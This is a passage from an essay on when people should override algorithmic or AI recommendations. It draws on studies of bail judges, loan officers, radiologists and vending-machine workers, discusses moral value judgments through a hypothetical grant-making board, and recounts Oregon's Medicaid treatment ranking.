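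The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk, and made similar use of the facts it considered, such as prior arrests. The researchers then modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Goldberg had modeled his psychologists. The two models performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the stronger judges added something useful beyond the algorithm's facts, while the weaker judges added mostly noise.

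Much of this extra material was in a report that the judge received before each hearing, which included details the algorithm ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone. Judges usually made up their minds from the report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than stronger judges to release people whom court staff had flagged as dangerous to others or for another aggravating factor, although these flags did predict misconduct.

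Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decided whether to require money bail. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, and less on race. Knowing about a defendant's finances probably helps because a judge who wants to release someone but sets bail that the defendant can't afford has in effect sent him to jail. The stronger judges required money bail less often and were more likely to impose conditions such as drug treatment or supervision.

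The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on release from an earlier arrest, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next, unrelated defendant. It was hardly even evidence about the judge's own decisions, since a different judge had usually released the person. Like the photograph of the five children in the fund board's case, it had a strong influence but no bearing on the decision. Among all the judges, the drop was concentrated in defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk, and there was no detectable fall in misconduct among those they still released.

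The researchers rightly describe these findings as suggestive, because the survey was small and judges who attend to mental health may differ in other ways that the data do not record. The usual signs of expertise, such as years of experience and a law degree, made no clear difference to whether someone was among the stronger judges. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

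### Loan officers and contradictions

Lending provides more evidence that what people know matters. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit, beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned, when they collected and used more soft information, meaning information that is hard to put into numbers, such as an impression of how an owner runs her shop. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, so a person with excellent private information may still override badly.

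A person can also catch an AI's mistakes without any private information, by noticing that its reasons don't fit together. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan officers reviewed an algorithm's recommendations, and only some of them could see the main factors behind each one. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Decisions improved in a small number of cases, when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. An example would be a recommendation to reject an applicant that listed mostly factors in his favor.

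Officers who could see the factors did not override much more often than the others, but they chose better cases. They turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid their loans, without approving significantly more who would default. This is encouraging because an officer who finds a contradiction can point to the two conflicting factors, and an outsider can check them. She cannot do this with a vague sense that the applicant seems trustworthy.

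The same check may be less reliable with a language model. The loan algorithm's factors came from the model itself, but a chatbot writes its explanation as part of its answer, and a fluent explanation may be consistent even when the recommendation is bad. A contradiction is a good reason to object, but not finding one is weaker evidence that the recommendation is sound.

### Splitting the difference

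People who have private information often use it clumsily. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have private information about the case.

A hypothetical shop manager expects to sell 200 umbrellas and 200 lamps, but her algorithm predicts 100 of each. She knows that a festival next door will bring in another 100 umbrella buyers. Her lamp estimate is just a hunch, and the algorithm's is correct. If she splits the difference and orders 150 of each, she will have 50 umbrellas too few because she trusted the algorithm too much, and 50 lamps too many because she trusted it too little.

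An online experiment tested this by having participants predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised their errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used cut their errors by 25 percent, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. People who know what the algorithm has already counted can more easily tell whether they have anything to add. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut errors by 34 percent.

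With this method, the manager would start from the algorithm's 100 umbrellas, add 100 for the festival, and leave the number of lamps unchanged. She would have to say what she knows and how much difference it makes. The method would also have stopped Moehring's radiologists from counting the same shadow twice. If the algorithm is a language model, she may not need to override it, since she can tell it about the festival and ask for a new forecast.

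For the fund's board, the director's promise to the five families is like the festival. A general feeling that 2,000 lives sounds too optimistic is more like the hunch about lamps, and moving halfway toward it, say by giving half of the money to each proposal, would be a poor way to respond. (In the board's case it would also be useless if the drug treatment could not start without the full $10 million.)

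### Finding the cases where a person helps

An organization with good records can test when people's opinions are worth having instead of relying on them to judge. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort past cases into groups that the available algorithms can't usefully tell apart, then check whether the expert's opinion is related to the outcome within each group. Future predictions should take the opinion into account in groups where it is. In the other groups, the organization can ignore the opinion and save the expert's time.

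The minimum gain from using the expert's predictions can be calculated. Suppose outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, and let c be the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes within a group. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if the expert's predictions have no straight-line relationship with the outcomes. Within the group, a simple formula fitted to the expert's predictions has an average squared error at least 4c² below that of any of the algorithms, apart from a small allowance because the algorithms may still have a little predictive power there. The expert can therefore improve the predictions even if she is less accurate than the algorithms overall, as long as her predictions contain relevant information that theirs lack.

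Emergency doctors appear to pass this test. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied patients who came to hospital with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score uses nine facts about each patient to estimate whether they need hospital treatment. The doctors had also examined the patients, and their decisions about whom to admit helped predict which patients with the same score would suffer a serious problem. This was true for most values of the score.

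The X-ray results in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* are harder to interpret. Eight algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 X-rays for a fully or partly collapsed lung, and the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms overall. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30 percent. Alur and colleagues found that within this group the radiologists' answers were more closely related to the truth than the algorithms' answers, which were identical and so could not distinguish between patients.

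That does not mean the radiologists should have overruled the algorithms. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had made the final decision.

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected (of 42) | Real collapses missed (of 106) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
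| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

By overriding the algorithms, two radiologists would have gained a single correct answer, and the other would have lost nine. Their opinions were still useful. Before a radiologist gave an opinion, the chance that one of these patients had a collapsed lung was 72 percent. It fell to 49 percent if radiologist 1 disagreed with the algorithms and rose to 79 percent if she agreed. Her disagreement was therefore a good reason to order another test rather than send the patient home.

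In arguments about human oversight, it is easy to miss that an objection can contain real information and still be too weak to reverse the recommendation. The X-ray figures may overstate how well the three radiologists did, because the "truth" was the majority opinion of five other radiologists who shared their habits.

### Limiting the number of overrides

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that experts might outperform statistical rules if they departed from them less often, but nobody had properly tested the idea. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from July 2026 that comes close to a proper test. The researchers worked with a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decides how much of each product to put in each machine. The workers who supervise it may know things it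 does not, such as that the office around a machine is about to close for a week.

The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three conditions. Some could not override the system, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the recommended amount for at most two products per machine. Compared with no overrides, the two kinds of freedom had these effects:

| Condition | Stock in machines | Sales |
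|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95 percent lower | 1.19 percent lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28 percent lower | No harm |

Stocking less saves money unless customers find the machine empty. Workers who could override without limit removed some products that would have sold. Workers with a limit cut stock about two-thirds as much without losing sales, and Zhao and colleagues found that this was because they chose better products to cut. The benefits were greatest among experienced workers.

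If the workers had had no idea which of their objections were strongest, the limit would have achieved much less. It would still have reduced the damage by allowing fewer cuts, but the cuts would not have been better chosen. So the trial suggests that people who override too much may still be able to rank their objections, but act on too many of the weak ones. This fits the 1989 conjecture well, although vending machines are an easy test of it. A mistake means a few unsold or missing drinks, and workers who fill machines every week presumably see the results of their choices much sooner than a parole board does.

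In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out the best policy for a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. She should override only if the gain now is at least as large as the gain she can expect from saving the override for later. For example, with two cases left and one override, she should use it on the current case only if the gain is at least the average gain she expects from the last one.

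This makes the best policy depend on how gains are spread out, not how large they are. Suppose every override gains between 9 and 11 points, with an average of 10 and equal chances of being above or below it. The caseworker should use her override on the current case about half the time. Now suppose nine overrides in ten gain only 1 point, but the tenth gains 91. The average is still 10, yet she should now wait in nine cases out of ten, because a gain of 1 is not worth giving up the chance of 91. Multiplying every gain by a thousand would change neither answer. If true broken legs are rare and very important, as Meehl's example suggests, a person should follow the rule despite many small objections.

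In this model the caseworker always knows how much an override would gain, and overrides never do harm, so a limit can only make things worse by blocking some useful ones. Limits make more sense when people misjudge their own objections, as the vending workers did when they could override freely. An organization therefore needs to know roughly how good its people's objections are to choose a sensible limit. A strict limit on the few bail judges who beat the algorithm could have raised misconduct.

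Limits can also make overrides depend on timing. Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Overrides toward a service rose when people had recently left it, freeing up places. Overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules might explain the calendar pattern, but a family shouldn't have a worse chance of an exception just because it arrives in the last month of the fiscal year.

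Real exceptions also don't arrive at a steady rate. If a building closes for repairs, a vending worker may have good reason to cut 30 products in one machine, and a limit of two would stop her. The company could let her report the closure so the system recalculates everything, and apply the limit only to changes she can't explain this way. Similarly, the fund's board could save its limited vetoes for objections that remain after the AI has read the director's letter.

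## Does this evidence carry over from forecasts to value judgments?

Suppose the AI has read the director's letter and still recommends malaria prevention, and the board members still feel that this is wrong. Someone who knows the research on experts and statistical rules might tell them to set the feeling aside, and might argue by analogy:

1. Statistical rules usually forecast at least as well as experts.
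2. Experts who override a rule usually make its results worse.
3. An AI's value judgment is to the board's intuition as a rule's forecast is to an expert's.
4. So the board should rarely override the AI's value judgments.

Premises 1 and 2 hold up well for forecasts. Some people, such as doctors who had examined their patients, did better than the rule, but a board with no special information shouldn't count on doing the same.

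Premise 3 is much weaker. The psychologists, parole interviewers and hiring managers in these studies were all trying to predict or detect something, and researchers checked their judgments against a diagnosis, an arrest record or a resignation. None of them was making a value judgment, such as how much a promise matters. Someone could therefore accept every result in this literature and still reject premise 3, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

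Lawyers have a similar argument about courts and public agencies. Some hold that people have a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, but no right to a human one. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that this assumes we know what makes a decision better. One of her examples is a self-driving car that must hit either five people or one. With good sensors, the car might predict almost exactly what injuries each person would suffer, but its programmers may still not know whether it ought to turn. Better predictions don't remove this uncertainty about what one ought to do, which Cox calls normative uncertainty.

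### The missing criterion

We can check whether a weather app is reliable without knowing any meteorology. If it predicts rain within half an hour, we can go outside and look. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath gave this example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She contrasted it with a disagreement between the philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard. Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges acts by how much good they do overall, while Korsgaard follows Kant and often reaches different answers. We can't go outside to see which of them is right, so we have to use our own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

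Without a criterion, a researcher can't do most of the calculation that explained Goldberg's results. She could still calculate J, which measures how closely a judge behaves like a formula, from the board's past decisions alone. But E, G and C all involve the correct answers, so to calculate them she would need to know which grants the board should have made.

The benefit of consistency depends on G, the agreement between the judge's policy and the best one. G was 0.68 for Goldberg's typical psychologist, so consistency helped. If G had been −0.5, the policy's judgments would have tended to be the opposite of the best policy's. With Goldberg's other figures, and ignoring C, the judge's accuracy would then be −0.18 and the formula's −0.23. Applying a bad policy more consistently therefore makes its judgments less accurate, and we can't tell whether an AI's moral weights are good from how consistently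 it applies them.

Moral intuitions could perhaps serve as the missing observations, but the comparison with science fails just when people want expert help, as Cholbi (2018) explains in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*. Philosophers do count it against a moral theory if it implies something that seems plainly wrong, much as scientists count failed predictions against a theory. But physicists who disagree about a theory can often agree about what they observed, while people consult a moral expert when they disagree about the moral "observations" themselves, and partly to learn what they ought to observe.

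The fund's board is in that position. The AI's recommendation fails if the board tests it against its feeling about the five children, and the feeling fails if the board tests it against the principle that every life counts equally. Each test assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Philosophers often respond by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. This could make the board's views more coherent, but it wouldn't provide an independent check on them, as looking outside does for a forecast of rain.

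McGrath thinks this difference between morality and the weather is one of degree. Social unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. But such feedback is slow and hard to interpret, and the fund would get very little of it. The families of people who died because the fund chose wrongly might never learn that the fund exists.

### What "right" would mean

How far premise 3 fails depends partly on what makes a moral answer correct, which philosophers have long disputed. Moral realists think moral truths don't depend on anyone's beliefs or preferences. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares them to geographical facts, such as the fact that Tartu is in Estonia.

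If moral realism is correct, the board and the AI are like two thermometers that give different readings. One may well be more accurate, and it could be the AI, so the analogy with forecasting works in principle. But we trust a thermometer because somebody has checked it, for instance in ice water. Nobody has done the equivalent for the board's moral judgment or the AI's, and we can't learn from the forecasting studies which is more accurate.

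Another view is that the right answer is the one people would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts, were calm and impartial, and thought the matter through. On this view, a person's intuition and the AI's verdict are both a sort of forecast of what people would conclude after reflection. The research on rules carries over best here, because people do reflect and we can observe some of the results. An AI might predict the board's considered opinion better than a member who has just seen a photograph of the five children.

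However, reflection may not have a single end point. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines using simulations to find out how our values would differ if we had read the same writers in a different order. If the order matters, one careful reflection could favor the drug and another malaria prevention. In that case, the AI couldn't be better than the board at predicting the right answer until somebody decided whose reflection counts and under what conditions.

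Korsgaard tries to avoid this problem by arguing that anyone who acts at all is committed to certain moral principles, so people who reason correctly from those principles will agree. McGrath replies that if there is a correct procedure for reaching moral answers, some people will carry it out better than others. By the same reasoning, an AI might carry it out better than some people do.

Other philosophers think that moral answers depend on the attitudes people actually have. On this view, the board's intuition is evidence about the answer and also partly determines it. Goldberg's psychologists, by contrast, couldn't make a patient psychotic by rating him as psychotic. If rightness depends on the board's own values, the AI can't prove the board wrong by showing that most people value something else.

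Even so, a passing reaction can differ from a person's settled attitude. A father who shouts that he never wants to see his son again is usually not reporting what he values. A board member might recoil from the AI's recommendation even though she has believed for twenty years, and still believes, that the fund should save as many people as possible. The AI's recommendation would then be closer to her values than her reaction is. Her confidence in the reaction wouldn't show that it reflects her values. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, define a moral intuition as an automatic judgment held with substantial confidence, unlike a guess. A reaction can be that strong and still fade within days.

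It also matters whose attitudes count. If moral answers depend on a whole culture's code, a single board member can be wrong about them, and an AI trained on that culture's writing might know better. If they depend on the board's attitudes, the AI needs to know about this particular board.

The board doesn't have to settle this dispute before it votes. Whichever of these views is right, the forecasting studies aren't evidence that the AI's weights are better than the board's.

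### Is the AI's verdict a statistical rule?

Premise 3 also treats the AI's verdict as if it came from a statistical rule. In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl called a method actuarial only if it was automatic and rested on empirically established relations between the data and what the user wants to know. A computer program can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose a programmer makes it print "dependent personality" whenever a patient gives an answer that one psychologist regards as a sign of dependence. The program automates the psychologist's opinion, which nobody has shown to be correct. Goldberg similarly recommended replacing a decision-maker's judgment with a rule fitted to outcomes if there was information about how the cues related to those outcomes.

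Developers can't fit a language model's moral verdicts to past dilemmas with known right answers, because no such record exists. Some collections of dilemmas come with answers, but those answers are people's moral opinions. Developers instead train a model to predict text, then adjust it so that its answers get better ratings from people or from other models. They often also write down principles for it to follow.

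Ratings are data too, and training on them establishes a relation between the model's answers and people's approval. This makes the model's verdict something like an actuarial forecast of approval. If the model recommends malaria prevention, many of the people whose ratings shaped it would probably approve. But the ratings can't show whether their approval is good evidence about what is right.

The AI is therefore more like an automated expert than like Goldberg's sum of five scores. It may be an excellent expert, since it was trained on far more moral argument than any board member has read. But studies in which rules beat experts aren't evidence in its favor, just as they wouldn't be evidence in favor of a newly hired ethics consultant. They aren't evidence for the board either, because nobody has checked the board's moral judgments against known answers. So premise 3 no longer gives a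 reason to favor the AI over the board.

Some AI systems apply an explicit moral rule, such as saving as many lives as possible. Cox argues that choosing one objective in advance is a poor response to normative uncertainty. Suppose the board thinks that only the number of lives matters, but accepts that promises might matter too. Two malaria programs would each save 2,000 lives, and choosing one of them would break a promise. A system that counts only lives might pick the program that breaks the promise, although the other program saves as many lives and is better if promises matter. The system would also break even the most solemn promise if doing so saved 2,001 lives instead of 2,000, because it ignores how much is at stake if promises matter. A language model can weigh several moral views at once, so this criticism applies to it only if someone has given it a single goal.

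### Values that a formula leaves out

Dawes and colleagues accepted that a clinician might have grounds to reverse a rule's conclusion if the rule left out utilities, meaning how good or bad the possible results would be. Suppose a formula gives a lump an 8 percent chance of being cancer and so classifies it as harmless. A doctor can accept that forecast and still order a biopsy. If she thinks missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, she should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5 percent.

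The same article warns that informal adjustment often does harm, so the board should not take this as permission to veto the AI. A doctor who relies on a general feeling that cancer is terrible may order a biopsy at a 2 percent chance of cancer one day and skip one at 10 percent the next. She would do better to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, calculate the cut-off from that, and use it for every patient.

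The AI must have used some weights to reach its verdict, but nobody at the fund chose them, and the AI may not have stated them. The board can ask what they are, replace any it rejects and have the AI work out the verdict again. A modest extra weight for the five children won't change the verdict, given the factor of 500.

If the board instead believes that no multiplier can express its duty to the five children, it shouldn't invent one. It can state the duty in words, such as "we help identified people in urgent need before we prevent future deaths," and then ask what else that principle would require. The fund might have to give up malaria prevention altogether, since there will always be another identified person in urgent need. Members who can't accept that result don't hold the principle as stated.

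### Lessons that apply to values too

Inconsistency is harmful no matter what makes moral answers right. If a board approves a proposal on Monday and rejects an identical one on Friday, and nothing relevant has changed, we know that at least one of those decisions was wrong, even without a criterion for the right answer. Pierson gives the example of committees that decide whether medical research may go ahead, which reach different conclusions about which studies carry only "minimal risk." When two committees apply the same regulation to the same study and disagree, one has made a mistake, even if an outsider can't tell which.

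The fund should therefore be suspicious of an objection that comes and goes. It should also ask the AI the same question several times, changing the wording and the order of the proposals. If the recommendation keeps changing, the board has little reason to defer to it.

Vivid cases can distort value judgments too. The fund's board is probably at least as susceptible to them as the weaker bail judges were, particularly because the vivid case is one of the options it is choosing between. The board can't measure the damage by counting later arrests, but it can ask whether its members would accept the influence if they noticed it. Hardly anyone would want the choice of photograph to decide who lives. A visit to the children's hospital is harder to dismiss, because members might learn something about the disease that the proposal left out.

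The research applies most directly to the forecasts that a value judgment relies on. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a man who has decided to support whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and who asks a friend who works in the field which one that is. He relies on her for a fact and draws the moral conclusion himself. Similarly, the fund's board can rely on the AI's estimate of $5,000 per life without accepting its view of what matters, if the AI has a good record with such estimates.

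*Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* warns that failing to separate facts from values leads to wasted knowledge and unnecessary disputes. For example, a board member who dislikes the verdict can easily start to doubt the malaria figures. The board can then spend an hour debating mosquito nets when its members actually disagree about what the fund owes the five children.

### Substitutes for a criterion

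McGrath suggests one way to build a track record without a criterion for who was right. If I have usually come to agree with you after our past moral disagreements, I have some reason to think you are right in our present one. The fund could keep this kind of record by revisiting old disputes between the board and the AI. If the board found that it now agreed with the AI in 28 of 40 disputes, it should give less weight to its own next objection of the same kind.

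Such a record is easy to distort. The board may have come to agree with the AI because it kept producing fluent arguments, or because people tend to accept decisions they can't change. The fund could reduce both problems by hiding what the AI recommended and what the board decided, and by including reviewers who took no part in the original dispute. Pierson raises a harder problem. Someone with terrible moral judgment may look back on terrible advice and approve of it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still tell whether a friend got her to the station.

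People sometimes apply the same test to history. Among utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. McGrath agrees that a record like this counts in favor of utilitarianism, although she would want to compare it with the records of rival theories. A utilitarian would also choose the AI's recommendation to save the greater number, but the record would give that recommendation little support here. Bentham and Mill's successes were about who counts morally, and the board already accepts that the 2,000 people count. Its members disagree about whether the fund owes the five children something more.

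Another possible substitute is consistency across similar cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring AI systems' moral competence by structural conditions instead of comparing their answers with people's. *Position* (2026) argues that tests should also check whether a system can work out what its moral commitments entail in practice. A board can test itself in a similar way by changing details it considers irrelevant and seeing whether its answer changes.

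Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one, because consistent judgments can still be wrong. An official who rejects every applicant of a certain religion is perfectly consistent. People may also disagree about which cases are alike. If the board thinks that knowing the children's names makes a moral difference and the AI treats the names as irrelevant, each could be consistent by its own standard.

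Agreement among independent judges helps only if the judges are fairly good. If eleven people judge a case independently and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 25 percent of the time. To know which situation we are in, we would need the criterion for correct judgments that we are trying to replace with agreement.

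Independent judgments are also hard to get from AI systems, since many learned from similar text. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens having language models evaluate each other's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework. People can share blind spots too, which is why almost everyone in some societies once accepted slavery.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that people and models often reach the same moral verdict for different reasons. When someone offers a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, for example, people frequently call the excuse irrelevant to the duty, while models tend to call the whole situation morally wrong. Agreement for different reasons can make a verdict more credible, but it is a poor guide to whether people and models will agree on the next case, where their reasons may lead to different verdicts.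 Cecchini and colleagues expect some conflicts between intuitions to persist even after people have corrected for bias and explained their reasons, and would leave these to public discussion and political decision.

Accuracy on the factual parts is the substitute that is easiest to measure and to overrate. The fund can check how accurate the AI's past estimates of costs and deaths were, and if they were poor, it should distrust any verdict that depends on them. But even excellent estimates are no evidence about whether equal weights are correct.

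Later endorsement comes closest to a real criterion, at least for anyone who thinks careful reflection tends to improve moral views. Consistency is more useful for identifying bad objections than for confirming good ones, and agreement is less reliable than either unless the judges are independent.

### What the board can check before it votes

The drug would cost $2.5 million for each life it is likely to save. Suppose the fund's minutes show that last year the board turned down a named patient whose treatment cost $300,000, because the money could save more people elsewhere. The members' present reaction conflicts with that decision, and they can see this without trusting the AI's moral judgment. They may have been wrong last year, or the cases may differ in a way that matters. But if they still endorse last year's decision and can't explain the difference, they should give their reaction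 little weight.

Suppose instead that the minutes show the board has always put identified people in urgent need first, whatever the disease and whether or not the proposal included a photograph, and that its members still endorse those decisions years later. Their objection reflects a stable conviction, and the failures of psychologists and bail judges are no good reason to discard it. They could still be wrong to let 2,000 people die for its sake, but showing that would require a moral argument about what the fund owes to the five children and to the 2,000.

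In both cases, the board should leave the estimate of 2,000 lives alone unless it has information that the AI lacks.

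## What happened when people vetoed a formula's priorities?

The fund and its board are invented, but public bodies have faced similar choices. Oregon's health commissioners threw out a ranking of medical treatments in 1990, a federal court set aside a rule about donor lungs in 2013, and Boston's school superintendent withdrew a computer-generated timetable in 2017. In each case a fixed procedure had ranked people's interests, and many people thought the result was wrong.

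These procedures were far simpler than current AI systems. Oregon's formula was a single division, the lung rule depended on the patient's age, and Boston's program searched for the best timetable according to goals that people had given it. None of them could read or answer an objection. The cases are also famous because people protested, and rankings that everyone accepts rarely make the news. The three cases therefore can't show how often vetoes are right, but there are enough records to check what the objectors had noticed.

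### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. According to lecture notes by Baker (1999), the program refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukemia, and the public outcry led legislators to look for a more defensible way to set limits. They decided to cover many more people but fewer treatments, and created a commission to rank treatments by importance. Medicaid would cover as many treatments from the top of the list as the budget allowed.

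The commission's first list covered about 1,600 combinations of a condition and a treatment, and ranked them by this formula:

cost per healthy year = cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for good health, with values based on surveys. A year of chronic pain or similar discomfort counted as 0.747 of a healthy year. By this method, removing an inflamed appendix cost $122 per healthy year.

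Every member of the commission found the result unacceptable, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan. The formula ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. It ranked capping a broken tooth about level with surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother.

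Some of the critics had misread the list, which compared treatments by their benefit per dollar. For the price of one ectopic pregnancy operation, the state could cap 105 teeth. Suppose, with invented figures apart from that ratio, that a cap costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for four years. That is 0.4 healthy years, at $100 per healthy year. An operation that costs $4,200 and gives a woman 42 healthy years also costs $100 per healthy year. The formula would therefore give 105 capped teeth the same value as the rest of the woman's life.

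Someone who understands this can still object. She might think the figure of 0.1 exaggerates how much a capped tooth improves a person's life, which would be a factual error. Or she might think no number of capped teeth is worth a life, in which case the formula leaves out a value.

### Bad data or a duty to rescue?

In 1986 the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the sense of duty to save people facing imminent death, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. He thought this duty was very important morally, but worried that it was becoming a compulsion "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*).

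In a 1991 paper on Oregon, David Hadorn blamed the list's failure on a clash between cost-effectiveness and this duty. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* describes his paper as an attempt to analyze the public's outrage. If Hadorn was right, better data would not have prevented this failure.

David Eddy asked in the same year whether the method itself had failed, and found many problems in how Oregon had applied it. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his paper, mentions errors in the costs and imprecise descriptions of patients' health. Baker adds that the categories were too broad and that some estimates of treatment outcomes were wrong. Errors like these can move a cheap treatment far up or down the priority list. If a cap really improves quality of life by 0.02 instead of 0.1, it costs $500 per healthy year, not $100.

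Eddy also thought the formula left out a value. The surveys asked people to rate life in various conditions, but people also care whether others get the treatment they need. He called this "vicarious utility" and wanted to measure it with new survey questions. *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) partly supports him, because people's ratings of health conditions did not match their choices about which patients to treat. But those choices were not consistent enough to replace the ratings.

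The best evidence about Oregon's data comes from *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996), which compared successive versions of the list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list had essentially no correlation with those estimates (−0.08). The 1991 list, which the commissioners had re-ranked largely by judgment, had a correlation of 0.39.

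The comparison is rough because it can include only treatments that someone had studied, but it suggests that the commissioners' revisions brought the list closer to the formula's goal than the formula itself had. Their objection was useful even to someone who cares only about cost-effectiveness, because a ranking that puts thumb-sucking above grave illness may well contain bad numbers. Eddy seems to have been right about the data. Hadorn may also have been right that people would have rejected an accurate list, but Oregon never produced one to test this.

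The Oregon case gives the fund's board little support. The commissioners objected that preventing death matters more than fixing teeth, and both of the fund's options prevent deaths. The list also ranked treatments without naming any patients, so the commissioners' objection didn't depend on believing that identified people have a stronger claim than unidentified ones.

One argument for that further belief is that each of the five children will certainly die without the drug, while nobody loses much if the fund turns down malaria prevention, which might lower the risk of death by one in a thousand for each of two million people. The reply is that these small losses add up to 2,000 deaths. Someone who didn't know whether she would be among the five or the two million would have a better chance of survival if the fund chose prevention. A defender of the duty to rescue can answer that we know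 who the five are and owe each of them a justification, but the fund owes the 2,000 a justification too.

### Putting the missing value into the formula

Oregon's commissioners abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which they ranked mainly by what the public said was important. Treatments that prevent death from a sudden illness and lead to full recovery came first, and maternity care came second. Infertility treatment was fifteenth. The commissioners then moved individual treatments up or down the list by hand.

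Federal lawyers objected to the new list. They argued that the survey ratings might reflect prejudice against disabled people, since a low rating for life with a disability makes extending such a life look less valuable. The commissioners disagreed but removed the ratings to get the plan approved. Robert Kaplan, who had developed the ratings for Oregon, was angry because the change, though meant to protect disabled people, made the list undervalue treatments that improve their lives without saving or fully curing them.

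The version of Oregon's list that took effect in 1994 started with a computer ranking based on cost and on whether a treatment prevented death. The commissioners then moved about 75 percent of the entries by hand, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*.

In 2006 the commission included importance in a new formula. It weighted each of nine categories from 1 to 100 and multiplied the weight by scores for matters such as the patient's suffering, the effect on other people and how well the treatment works. Treatment for schizophrenia scored 3,600, compared with 2 for a mild sprain. This time the commissioners moved fewer than 5 percent of the entries by hand.

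The commissioners had chosen weights that fitted their own views, so the small number of corrections doesn't prove that the new ranking was right. Their views had also changed since 1991, when they put life-saving treatment for sudden illness first. In 2006 they gave prevention a weight of 95 and the treatment of fatal conditions such as appendicitis only 40. The priority given to rescue was therefore less stable than the reaction of 1990 might suggest. The new ranking had little practical effect, though, since DiPrete and Coffman expected almost the same treatments to go without funding.

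In England, the health service's advisory body, NICE, similarly met public opposition in 2005 when it applied its usual cost-effectiveness standard to expensive cancer drugs. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes how local health managers refused to pay for one patient's breast cancer drug, Herceptin, and then gave in under pressure. In 2009 NICE relaxed its standard for life-extending treatments given to patients who did not have long to live. A written standard like this at least covers patients whose cases get no press coverage.

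Oregon is still the only state with such a list, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, but the federal government has told it to phase out the arrangement by January 1, 2027. After that, Oregon can't refuse to cover a treatment because of its rank.

### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

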